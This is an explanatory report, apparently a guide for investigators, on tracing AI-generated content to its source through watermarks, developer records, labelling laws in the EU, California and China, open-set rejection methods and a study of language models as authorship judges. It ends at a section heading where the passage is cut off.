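A mark shows that a developer's tool probably processed the content, but the tool may not have originated it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, and that the results can carry its watermark even if the ideas or text came from elsewhere. A student who wrote an essay and had Claude correct it could therefore get the same positive result as one who had Claude write it. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed texts. The usual false-positive rate applies only to texts without a watermark.

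Marks can also end up on content that the developer's tools never handled. One criterion in a European Commission study (2026) of ways to mark AI-generated text was how hard a mark is to learn and forge. Distillation can cause misattribution without any forgery, because a model trained on another model's watermarked text can pick up a detectable trace of the watermark. A watermark test might then point to the original model's developer even though a different company's model wrote the text.

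Outsiders cannot easily examine a positive result. OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it found a watermark, so a score just above the threshold looks the same as one far beyond it. Anyone who disputes the result has to rely on the company that produced it, since only that company has the key. An investigator should ask the developer for the score, the length of text tested and the false-positive rate, and look for other evidence before naming the developer in a serious case.

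### When the checkers find nothing

OpenAI offers a public web tool that checks images, audio and PDFs for marks. In its documentation, OpenAI tells users to treat a negative result as "an absence of detected evidence, not proof that the content is human-created". The file may have come from an older model or an unsupported product, or it may have lost its marks through editing, compression or conversion. The tool does not check for output from other companies' models, so a negative result does not make them less likely to be the source.

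Anthropic has a free tool that checks files for Content Credentials. Its text detector is in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own outputs. Much like OpenAI, Anthropic explains that its detector can miss text from Claude if the text was written before Anthropic added watermarks to that model, if the passage is too short, or if someone has rewritten or translated it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also fail to mark its text reliably when a user changes certain randomness settings.

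Google lets anyone upload an image, video or recording to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. Google's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, warns that the answer may be unclear if the content was too simple or the edit too small to watermark. According to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to add context. An investigator should distinguish the watermark result from Gemini's opinion about whether a picture looks artificial.

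Even the reported watermark result can be unreliable. When the fact-checking site Lead Stories checked a video in July 2026, Gemini first reported a watermark and later contradicted that result for the same file (Schenk, 2026, *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*). It makes sense to test each file in a new chat, repeat the test and save every answer.

If all these checks are negative, an investigator can conclude only that the checkers found no mark from the developers they cover. The same result could come from text written by a person, by ChatGPT for a user in the United States, by Claude and later translated, or by a model that nobody has catalogued. The missing mark therefore doesn't justify reporting the text as human or as the work of an unlisted model.

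The result still has some value, and it is possible to estimate how much. Suppose a detector finds 80% of marked passages and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. A marked passage then gives a negative result 20% of the time and an unmarked one 99% of the time, so a negative result cuts the odds that the passage was marked by a factor of about five. If editing has reduced detection to 17%, the factor is only 1.2. (Where those odds start depends on the case.)

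But text from OpenAI may never have been watermarked. In October 2026 the company announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU and let API customers turn the feature on elsewhere. Suppose that half of the OpenAI text an investigator might encounter is marked (an invented figure). Even if the detector detects 80% of marked text, a negative result reduces the odds that OpenAI was the source by a factor of only 1.7.

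Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide and across its products, including supported models that customers reach through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A negative result should therefore be stronger evidence against a recent Claude model than against an OpenAI model. However, Anthropic's support page does not give the detection rate needed for the same calculation. Anthropic's commitment to mark new models also begins only when they launch, so an investigator could not assume that the internal model behind its mathematics paper, for example, had watermarked its text.

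The finding should list each checker separately, with the date, the file or passage tested and the exact result. "No watermark found" could mean the investigator tested for one developer's mark or for ten. For text, it may mean nobody ran a test, since an investigator without approved access cannot use OpenAI's or Anthropic's detector.

### Developers' own records

A developer may be able to find the conversation in which its model produced an output by searching its stored outputs for a distinctive passage. If it finds a match, it can look up the account, the time and the exact model version. A match of several hundred consecutive words would leave little doubt that the text had passed through the service. The developer would still have to check that the words first appeared in the model's reply, because the user may have pasted them in.

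OpenAI has used its records to investigate political influence campaigns. In October 2026 it announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). According to OpenAI, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators used seven false journalist identities, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. OpenAI could connect the material to accounts on its own service and describe how the operators had used them, while a reader of one of the articles might at best have suspected ChatGPT from the style.

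Records can also identify an unreleased model, but only if the developer searches transcripts of internal use as well as customers' conversations. Anthropic found its three security incidents in transcripts of its own tests.

An account does not always lead to the person responsible. Its owner may have registered under a false name, or may run an application that thousands of other people use. In the second case, the developer would know which model produced the text and which business paid for it, but would need that business's records to trace the user.

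Developers cannot log the replies of models that other people run on their own computers. Z.ai could have logged Ox Alpha's replies while it was running the model itself, but once it published the weights, anyone could run the model privately without Z.ai receiving the prompts or answers. A text watermark is also unreliable in this case, because whoever runs the model controls the software that picks the tokens.

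Even for a hosted service, the records may be incomplete. Companies delete conversations after a time, and some business customers have agreements that the developer won't keep them. If a cloud provider runs the model for its own customers, it may hold the only logs. Searching for an exact passage can also fail if someone has rewritten it. When a developer reports finding nothing, the investigator should ask which services and dates it searched and whether it looked for edited versions.

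A developer may be reluctant to confirm that its model wrote something harmful, and outsiders usually cannot inspect its logs. A confirmation is easier to trust than a denial, because a company rarely gains from admitting responsibility, although it may benefit from publicising a campaign that it detected and stopped. An independent auditor could examine the matching conversation without making users' data public.

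### What the laws require

Laws in the European Union, California and China require some AI companies to mark their outputs. These laws differ in how much the mark has to reveal.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the mark name the provider? | No | Yes | Yes, by name or code |
| Must it name the model? | No | Yes, the system's name and version | No |
| Types of content | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Text, images, audio and video |
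| Must the provider offer a checker? | Yes, under the voluntary code | Yes, free to the public | No |
| Start date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark outputs in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect them as "artificially generated or manipulated". It does not require the mark to identify the provider. The duty applies to open-source systems too. It does not apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplies, or to some uses in law enforcement.

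The duty to mark AI outputs began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The EU granted the extra time in an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which it published nine days before the duty began (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Outputs that these older systems produced during those four months may therefore lack a mark even if the provider complied with the law.

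The code of practice explains how companies can meet the duty. It is voluntary, but the European Commission has confirmed that signatories can use it to show that they comply, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, quotes the main provisions, under which signatories use signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The law firm PLMJ lists optional additions that the code recommends, including the names of the system and provider and the model's identifier and version.

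Signatories to the code must also provide free detection. IPTC describes this as a way for members of the public to check content, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their text detectors to approved organisations and say the restriction is consistent with the code. OpenAI also says the code does not require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words).

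An investigator now has to try each company's checker in turn. The code requires signatories to introduce a common solution by 2 February 2027. This could be a system that passes a query to the right detectors, or a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. A signpost would help an investigator find a developer not on the original list, if the developer had joined the scheme and the signpost had survived.

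Many developers have not signed the code. The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the providers' section on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai, whose models caused much of the confusion over code names, were not on the list. They still have to obey Article 50 if they offer covered systems in the EU, but they have not promised to follow the code's common approach to detection.

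California's AI Transparency Act is more useful for attribution. A hidden disclosure in each image, video or recording must give, as far as is feasible and reasonable, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free public tool that reads it. The legislature passed the act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment moved its start from January to August 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg confirmed in August 2026 that the rules had taken effect. The amendment also requires large online platforms to show users the provenance information in files, starting in January 2027.

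The act, however, applies only to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users, and it does not cover text, as CEPA, a policy research centre, points out. It also exempts services that offer only games, films, television or similar experiences not created by users. It therefore does not help an investigator trace an anonymous essay or an image from a small company's model.

China's labelling measures require a visible label on many kinds of AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content, but it does not have to name the model. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. If a user asks for content without the visible label, the provider may supply it after explaining the user's responsibilities, but must keep the relevant logs for at least six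 months. During that period, the logs might show the source even if the content no longer does.

Chinese providers do not have to offer a public checker. Instead, platforms that distribute content must look for the metadata and tell readers whether a file is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. Platforms can apply the "suspected" label when the metadata is missing but they find other signs of AI generation. Readers then learn that an AI may have made the content, but not which company was responsible.

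None of the three laws guarantees marks on the outputs of unreleased models. California's law applies only to systems that the public can use, and China's generally applies to services offered to the public. The EU's act excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, as well as systems built and used solely for scientific research. Regular internal use within the EU might count as putting a system into service, so the act may still apply to some unreleased models.

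## Setting and testing a rule for answering "none of these"

If no watermark, signed record or log identifies the source, the investigator has to compare the output with the reference library and decide whether the best match is close enough to name as the source.

The usual method starts with a familiarity score F(x), which is higher the more an output x resembles the outputs of known models. The investigator computes F for a set of known models' outputs not used to build the classifier, and picks a threshold t that most of them exceed. With 1,000 such outputs, a threshold just above the 50th lowest score would reject 5% of them. The investigator then computes F for the disputed output, answers "none of these" if it falls below t, and otherwise names the best match.

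This recipe uses no outputs from unknown sources, so the threshold controls how often the method wrongly rejects known models, but not how often it rejects unknown ones. The rejection rate for unknown models depends on whether their outputs get low scores, and each way of computing F makes a different assumption about this.

### Familiarity scores

The simplest score is the leading candidate's share under the softmax formula:

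F(x) = max p(m), over all candidates m.

It assumes that the classifier will have low confidence on an unfamiliar output. But confidence can also be low when two known sibling models score about the same, and it can be high for an output unlike anything in the library. In the earlier example with five candidates, the leading candidate got 97% whether its raw score was −2 or −50, as long as the others were five points behind.

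The energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away. Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026), in *Face-trace*, use it to reject synthetic faces from unknown generators:

E(x) = −T log Σ exp(s(m)/T), with the sum running over all candidates m.

Here s(m) is the raw score for candidate m and T is a constant, set to 1 in the paper. High energy means low familiarity, so F(x) = −E(x). In the five-candidate example, the energy is about 2 in the first case and 50 in the second, so a threshold between them would reject only the second output. This method assumes that outputs from unknown sources get low raw scores for every candidate. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because the training loss depends only on the differences between the scores.

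Other methods ignore the candidates' scores and use the classifier's features, the list of numbers z that a neural network computes from an output just before it scores the candidates. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known model:

F(x) = −min (z − μₘ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₘ), over all candidates m,

where μₘ is the average feature list for model m and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how known outputs vary around their averages. A deviation counts for more in a direction where known outputs vary little. A density score instead places a small bell curve around the features zᵢ of each of N reference outputs and averages their heights at z:

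F(x) = log [ (1/N) Σ c · exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2σ²) ],

where σ is the width of the curves and c is a constant that makes each one a proper probability density. Giusti and colleagues use this score. Both scores assume that unknown sources land away from the known ones in a feature space that the network learned only to tell the known ones apart.

An investigator can also build a separate yes/no test for each model and answer "none of these" if every test is negative. OCC-CLIP, which Giusti and colleagues include in their comparisons, trains such a test on a few images from the target generator and a collection of other images. This approach assumes that the other images are representative of whatever else the investigator might encounter. False acceptances also accumulate across tests, as they do when checking for many watermarks. If each test wrongly accepts 5% of an unknown source's outputs,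 independently of the others, about 64% of those outputs will pass at least one of 20 tests.

A rank test compares the disputed output with n fresh reference outputs from one candidate, using any score that measures resemblance to that candidate:

p = (1 + number of reference outputs that score no higher than x) / (n + 1).

With 99 reference outputs, two of which score as low as the disputed one or lower, p is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 3%. If the candidate produced the disputed output under the same conditions as the references, that output is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking. Rejecting the candidate whenever p is at most 5% will therefore reject a true source at most 5% of the time. This rule needs at least 19 references, since p can't fall below 1/(n + 1) with n references.

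The same limit holds for a whole library of models. If the library includes the true source, the method can wrongly answer "none of these" only by rejecting that source, which happens at most 5% of the time. This guarantee requires no assumption about unknown sources, but it doesn't establish how often the test will reject every model when the source is unknown. It fails if the references and the disputed text were produced under different conditions, for example because the references answer other prompts or the disputed text has been edited.

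### From object recognition to attribution

These methods come largely from computer vision, where researchers wanted image classifiers to reject kinds of objects they weren't trained on. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) first formally defined the problem. It starts from the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a plane. If the machine is trained to separate dogs from birds and frogs, it classifies everything on the dogs' side of the plane as a dog, no matter how far it lies from any dog in the training data. In the paper's illustration, a raccoon falls on that side and is classified as a dog.

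They called this danger open space risk and defined it as a ratio:

R = (volume of accepted space far from the training examples) / (volume of all accepted space).

A good open-set classifier should keep both this risk and its errors on the training data low. Their method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second, parallel plane beyond the dogs and accepts only what lies between the two. The accepted region is smaller but still extends forever in the directions parallel to the planes.

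Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

If a library of ten models is tested on outputs from those ten and from ten unknown models, the test has an openness of 1 − √(20/30), or 18%. The formula depends only on the number of classes, not on how similar they are. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of unknown classes affected performance much more than openness did.

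OpenMax, by Bendale and Boult (2016), introduced a way for deep networks to reject inputs from unknown classes. It computes the average activations for each known class and fits a curve to the largest distances between training examples and their class average. For a new input, the curve gives the probability that its distance from the class average is extreme. OpenMax lowers the class's score accordingly and adds the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class. Bendale and Boult proved that this bounds the open space risk.

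But a bound on accepted space doesn't show that real unknowns fall outside it. On a benchmark of image generators, Yang and colleagues found that a plain classifier with a softmax threshold had an AUROC of 0.738 for unknown models, and adding OpenMax left it at 0.735. (Here AUROC compares the familiarity scores of known and unknown models' outputs.)

Vaze and colleagues gave a possible reason why elaborate methods had seemed better than they were. They compared three methods on standard image benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. When they trained the simple baseline better and used its highest raw score instead of its highest softmax probability, it became competitive with the best specialised methods. They suggested that more accurate classifiers also have better-calibrated confidence, so low confidence is a more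 reliable sign of an unfamiliar input.

The correlation was weaker across different kinds of network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

The link between accuracy on known models and detection of unknown ones is weaker still in Yang and colleagues' results for image generators. A method based on camera-style noise patterns attributed only 55% of known images correctly and had an AUROC of 0.69 for detecting unknown ones. RepMix, a method designed for attribution, attributed 94% correctly, but its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.72. An investigator therefore can't infer from high accuracy on known models that a method will reject unknown ones. Yang and colleagues point out that in object recognition, unknown images show different things from the known ones, while images from two generators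 may differ only in invisible traces.

The POSE method creates artificial unknowns. Small networks alter the traces in known models' images while leaving the content almost unchanged, and each new network learns to alter them differently from the earlier ones. The classifier then learns to separate the altered images from the originals. This raised the AUROC from 0.738 to 0.828, so preparing for unknowns can help. However, the method relies on the artificial traces resembling those of real unknown models, and the improvement was smaller for some kinds of model than for others.

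### When rejection is learnable at all

Theorists have asked whether any method could learn to reject unfamiliar data from known examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the task learnable if a single method approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of known examples grows, for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration.

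They prove that this is impossible if those combinations are unrestricted, because known and unknown data may then overlap. Suppose a known model and an unknown one can both write a certain sentence, as is normally the case with language models. The best decision about that sentence depends on how often each model writes it, but examples from the known model show only how often that model does.

Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many known distributions. Some of these have gaps between the observed examples where unknown data could lie.

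The task becomes learnable if unknown data always keep some minimum distance from known data. The method can accept everything within that distance of a known example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown, and it makes fewer false rejections as more examples fill in the known region. If that region also has a limited size, the investigator can calculate in advance how many examples are needed. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results when known and unknown data do not overlap and one of the two has a smooth probability density.

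Fang and colleagues suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data often have such properties. In attribution, however, nobody can guarantee a minimum distance between the library and an unexamined model. A private fine-tune can be as close to its base model as its maker likes. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". OOD, or out-of-distribution, is their term for unfamiliar data.

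Even if known and unknown sources differ, a classifier may not have learned the difference. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the two overlapped in its features. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

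Li and colleagues also tested whether better use of the features would solve the problem. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a separate classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, although a real investigator would not have examples of the unknowns. The classifier still could not fully separate the harder sets, so the features lacked the necessary information. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in the network they examined more closely, the features that worked best for detecting one set of unknowns made the score worse at detecting others.

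The paper's title somewhat overstates the case, since these methods often work well on benchmarks. But the results show why success against one group of unknown models may not carry over to another.

### Measuring the errors

Two rates describe how a rule performs at its chosen threshold:

false rejection rate = share of known models' outputs with F(x) < t

unknown-rejection rate = share of unknown sources' outputs with F(x) < t

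Raising the threshold for naming a source can only increase both the rate at which a method correctly rejects outputs from unknown models and the rate at which it wrongly rejects outputs from known ones, so neither rate means much without the other. For example, a method that always answers "none of these" has a perfect unknown-rejection rate but also rejects every output from a known model.

Papers use the term "false positive" for opposite errors. Infantino and colleagues use it when the method rejects a known model's output, while Giusti and colleagues use it when the method accepts an unknown source's output. Giusti and colleagues' FPR@95 is the share of unknown outputs accepted when the method accepts 95% of known ones. Subtracting it from 100% gives the unknown-rejection rate at a false rejection rate of 5%.

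AUROC summarises all possible thresholds in one number:

AUROC = P(F(known) > F(unknown)) + ½ P(F(known) = F(unknown)).

Suppose three outputs from known models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two from unknown sources score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each known output with each unknown one gives six pairs. The known output scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out that AUROC does not measure how well the classifier tells the known classes apart. A method could recognise every known model's output as familiar and still attribute it to the wrong known model. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) addressed this with the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of known outputs that the method accepts and attributes correctly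 against the share of unknown outputs that it accepts.

The area under this curve, AU-OSCR, is the chance that the method attributes a random known output correctly and scores it higher than a random unknown one. If the method attributed the output with a score of 0.8 to the wrong model, the two pairs that include that output would no longer count, and the AU-OSCR would be 3/6, or 0.50. AU-OSCR cannot exceed the accuracy on known models.

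However, both areas average over many thresholds, including ones nobody would use, while an investigator works at only one. *GHOST* (2025) makes this criticism of AU-OSCR and also reports how many unknowns a method accepts when its threshold is set to keep 95% of its original accuracy.

Summary metrics can hide how often a method fails to reject images from unknown generators, as Infantino and colleagues' results show. Their classifier identified the right generator for 96.7% of faces from ten known generators. They set the energy threshold on 2,000 images from those generators, aiming for 5% false rejections, and the rate on new images was 5.5%. The energy score's AUROC was 0.886, but the method rejected only 48% of the images from ten unknown generators and would have attributed the other 52% to known ones. The softmax score had almost the same AUROC, 0.885, and rejected 44%.

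An average rejection rate across unknown sources can also mislead, because it can hide large differences between them. Suppose a method is tested on 1,000 outputs from each of two unknown models, A and B. At the chosen threshold, it rejects 950 of A's outputs and 50 of B's. The average rejection rate is 50%, but the method wrongly attributes 95% of B's outputs to known models.

The average also depends on how many outputs the tester collects from each model. With 9,000 from A and 1,000 from B, it rises to 86%, although the method is no better at rejecting outputs from either model.

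The false rejection rate can vary just as much between models. If ten known models contribute equally to the test, an overall rate of 5% could mean 5% for each model, or 50% for one and none for the other nine. The results should therefore give the rejection rate for each model, known and unknown, at the threshold the investigator will use.

### Designing the test

To test rejection, testers usually leave some models out of the reference library and run the method on those models' outputs. The testers know that the correct answer for these outputs is "none of these". Holding back some outputs of a model that is in the library tests only whether the method recognises that model again.

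Which models to hold out depends on the kind of unknown source the investigator expects. Holding out GLM-5.3-Flash while keeping GLM-5.3 in the library tests whether the method detects a new version from a known family. Testing it on an unknown developer requires removing every GLM model and any fine-tunes of them. A method may do well on one test and badly on the other, so the tester should report the results separately.

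Yang and colleagues found that the AUROC of their method, POSE, depended on how the unknown image generators differed from the known ones. It was 0.88 for known designs trained on new datasets, 0.84 for new designs trained on known datasets, and 0.68 for models that differed from a known one only in the random seed. The overall AUROC of 0.83 is much higher than the result for this last group.

The tester must also keep the held-out models out of every earlier decision. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), OpenMax's developers tuned its settings on data that included unseen classes. That is reasonable during development, but the final test then needs different unknowns, because the settings may suit only the ones used for tuning.

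The tester should write down the score, the threshold and the list of held-out models before looking at any results. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* criticises evaluations that optimise thresholds on the test data and often report only the best result. An investigator with one disputed output can't try several thresholds and keep the one that works best.

Leaks can be hard to spot when a method builds on a network that someone else trained. Vaze and colleagues noticed that one network did not follow the general trend in their ImageNet results. Its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unseen categories, which improved its performance.

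Finally, known and unknown outputs must go through the same processing. Giusti and colleagues report an AUROC of 100% for their method, Proto-LeakNet, on unseen image generators, but they applied one component of the network, which weights features from different noise levels, only to the known images. When they applied it to both sets, the AUROC fell to 56.6%. With the threshold set to wrongly reject 5% of known images, the method then rejected about 8% of unknown images, little better than the 5% that random rejection would achieve.

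Giusti and colleagues explain that the unequal treatment was a diagnostic, and that a working system would have to treat all images alike because it could not know which were unknown. But they also use the 100% figure to rank Proto-LeakNet above other methods, and that comparison is weak evidence of how Proto-LeakNet would perform in an investigation.

Less obvious differences can have a similar effect. If the known images are all PNG files and the unknown ones are all compressed JPEGs, a method may learn to reject images because they are compressed. For text, the tester should match the prompts, languages and lengths across known and unknown sources. The test should also include edited outputs from known models, since otherwise a method that rejects anything unusual would score well on unknown sources even though it fails on ordinary edited text.

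### How many models the test covers

In a test of whether a method can reject outputs from new models, the sample size is the number of held-out models, however many outputs each one supplies. With 1,000 outputs from one held-out model, the tester can estimate that model's rejection rate to within about 3 percentage points. Another 100,000 outputs from the same model would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't show how often the method rejects outputs from other new models.

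Suppose a tester decides in advance that a model "evades" rejection if the method rejects fewer than half of its outputs. The tester holds out ten models and none of them evades. Let q be the share of evading models in the larger group from which the tester drew the ten at random. The chance of drawing ten that don't evade is

(1 − q)¹⁰.

If q were 26%, this chance would be about 5%. A larger q would make it even smaller, so the test rules out values of q above about 26% at 95% confidence. Despite the perfect result, the rule could therefore still fail to reject up to about a quarter of similar models. For n held-out models, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

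| Held-out models, none of which evades | Share of similar models that could still evade (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the ten does evade, the bound rises to 39%.

The calculation treats each held-out model as a separate random draw, but related models tend to succeed or fail together. Infantino and colleagues used 10,000 images from ten unknown generators, three of which were versions of StyleGAN. If those three count as one, the test covers eight independent sources, and even a perfect result would give a bound of 31%. Models that differ only in the random seed inflate Yang and colleagues' total of 53 in the same way. Testers should report the number of families as well as models.

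The bound also applies only to models like those in the test, and future models may differ. Testers usually choose models that are easy to obtain, which tend to be public, popular and at least a few months old. A new model may have a different design or have learned from a known model's outputs. Its developer might even have trained it to imitate another model's style. Testers can't calculate from the held-out models how common such cases will be.

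Splitting the models by release date brings the test closer to the investigator's real situation. The tester builds the library and sets the threshold using only models released before a certain date, then tests the method on models released afterwards. Repeating this with several dates shows whether rejection is getting harder, although the next generation of models may not follow the trend. The test cannot include models that a company uses only internally unless the company supplies their outputs.

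## Attributing a text with nothing else to go on

The simplest way to attribute a text from its words alone is to show it to a leading language model and ask which model wrote it. In November 2026, Desai and colleagues tested how well this works.

The study covered 2,542 English texts by 34 models from 11 laboratories. Each model wrote from the same 75 prompts (25 for short stories, 25 for news articles and 25 for op-eds), so the subject of a text could not reveal its source. Five leading models acted as judges. Each judge saw one text at a time, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates, and had to name the developer, the model family and the exact version.

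| Judge | Right laboratory, all texts | Right laboratory, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right laboratory, texts from the other eight | Right exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
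| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 99.8% of the texts from three laboratories, but an investigator with a single answer needs to know how often that answer is right. When Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic", it was right 51% of the time, and when it answered "OpenAI", 39%. It also gave one of those two names to most texts from xAI and MiniMax, about half of Zhipu's and more than a third of Moonshot's. Its rarer answers, which named one of the eight less prominent laboratories, were more reliable and were right 79% of the time.

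These percentages depend on the mix of texts. Each model contributed about 75 texts, but the three big companies' models probably account for a much larger share of the texts in circulation, where the answer "Anthropic" would therefore be right more often. The percentage of a company's texts that are attributed correctly can be misleading. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly attributed 83% of OpenAI's texts, but it answered "OpenAI" for 1,808 of the 2,542 texts and was correct for 14% of those.

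The judges could almost never name the exact model when it was recent. Fable 5.2 named the right model for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The stronger judges tended to name an older model from the same developer instead. If the developer was one of the big three, it was only slightly harder to identify when the model was new. Opus 5.5 still recognised the developers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which both came out after it did.

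Fable 5.2 did much worse on other developers' new models. It named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, but for none by K3. It named Alibaba for 89% of texts by Qwen3.6 27B, but for only 1% of those by Qwen3.8 27B. A judge that recognises a company's earlier models may therefore fail to recognise the next one.

### Shared style or a familiar name

A judge might attribute a Kimi text to Claude because the text reads like Claude's writing, or because the judge doesn't recognise the text and defaults to a famous model. A judge that is only guessing could perhaps learn to label its answer a guess. But if the text has Claude's style, any method that relies on style is likely to make the same mistake.

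Desai and colleagues used the judges' explanations to separate the two. Each answer included a list of observations about the text. The researchers grouped these observations into cues and identified the ones that distinguished each laboratory. For Claude, these included dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes. When the judges attributed an open-weight model's text to Claude, they usually cited few of these cues, which suggests that they were defaulting to a familiar name.

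By contrast, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and all three noted the same dry wit. Opus 5.5 also pointed to endings that return to the opening, and Argon to spaced dashes and asides in parentheses. Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude as well, but it found far fewer of Claude's habits in them than in K3's.

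An explanation is weak evidence on its own, since a judge that has settled on Claude may go looking for Claude's habits. The researchers therefore also measured style without the judges, using Burrows' Delta, a distance from literary scholarship. They counted 150 common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting, and computed

Δ(A, B) = (1/F) Σ |z_f(A) − z_f(B)|, with the sum running over the F features.

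Here z_f(A) is writer A's average for feature f, in standard deviations above or below the average of all texts. Two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.2 apart. The newest Kimi, GLM and MiniMax releases and Qwen3.8 Max were only 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, while the same companies' earlier releases were at least 0.27 away. (The halves contain less text, which adds noise and inflates their distance, so 0.2 is a rough yardstick.)

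The researchers also checked whether recent models look alike only because they all write densely. After they adjusted for six measures of density, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still nearest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax releases were still nearest to a GPT model. Distillation or other forms of imitation would explain this.

The two analyses partly conflict. The researchers conclude from the explanations that most open-weight texts attributed to Claude were cases of falling back. But they also conclude from the measurements that most wrong answers reflect similar style, because the more similar a model was to Claude relative to GPT, the more of its texts the judges attributed to Claude (a correlation of 0.85). That correlation concerns the choice between Claude and GPT, and a judge that recognises nothing may still pick the more similar of the two when the better answer would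 be neither.

### Whether a judge could have answered "unknown"

In the wording they print, Desai and colleagues told the judges to name the developer, family and version "as precisely as you can". That wording included no "unknown" option, although some replies named no model anyway. The experiment was therefore close to closed-set attribution, with whatever models the judge had learned about in training as the candidates.

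Each judge also gave a confidence score from 0 to 1, and an investigator could treat answers below a threshold as "none of these". The study's data can be used to calculate how many texts this would wrongly reject, but only for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A threshold of 0.40 for Fable 5.2 would have rejected 198 of those 973 texts, or 20%, including 196 for which the judge had named the right laboratory. For Argon, whose confidence scores were much higher, a threshold of 0.85 would have rejected 10%.

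The same breakdown isn't available for the other eight laboratories, so there are no unknown-rejection rates to compare with these false rejection rates. Texts by Kimi K3 may or may not have received lower confidence than genuine Claude texts. The reported confidence also covered the whole answer, including the exact version, so a judge with high confidence that a text came from Anthropic could still report 0.35 because it had low confidence about which Claude model wrote it.

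In a separate experiment, the same judges had to name the human author of a text, and their confidence helped indicate whether they were right. Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of at least 25%. A confidence threshold is therefore worth testing for AI texts too. It would probably work better against errors from falling back than against errors from shared style, because a good imitation of Claude gives the judge reasons to be confident.

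### Classifiers that meet an unseen model

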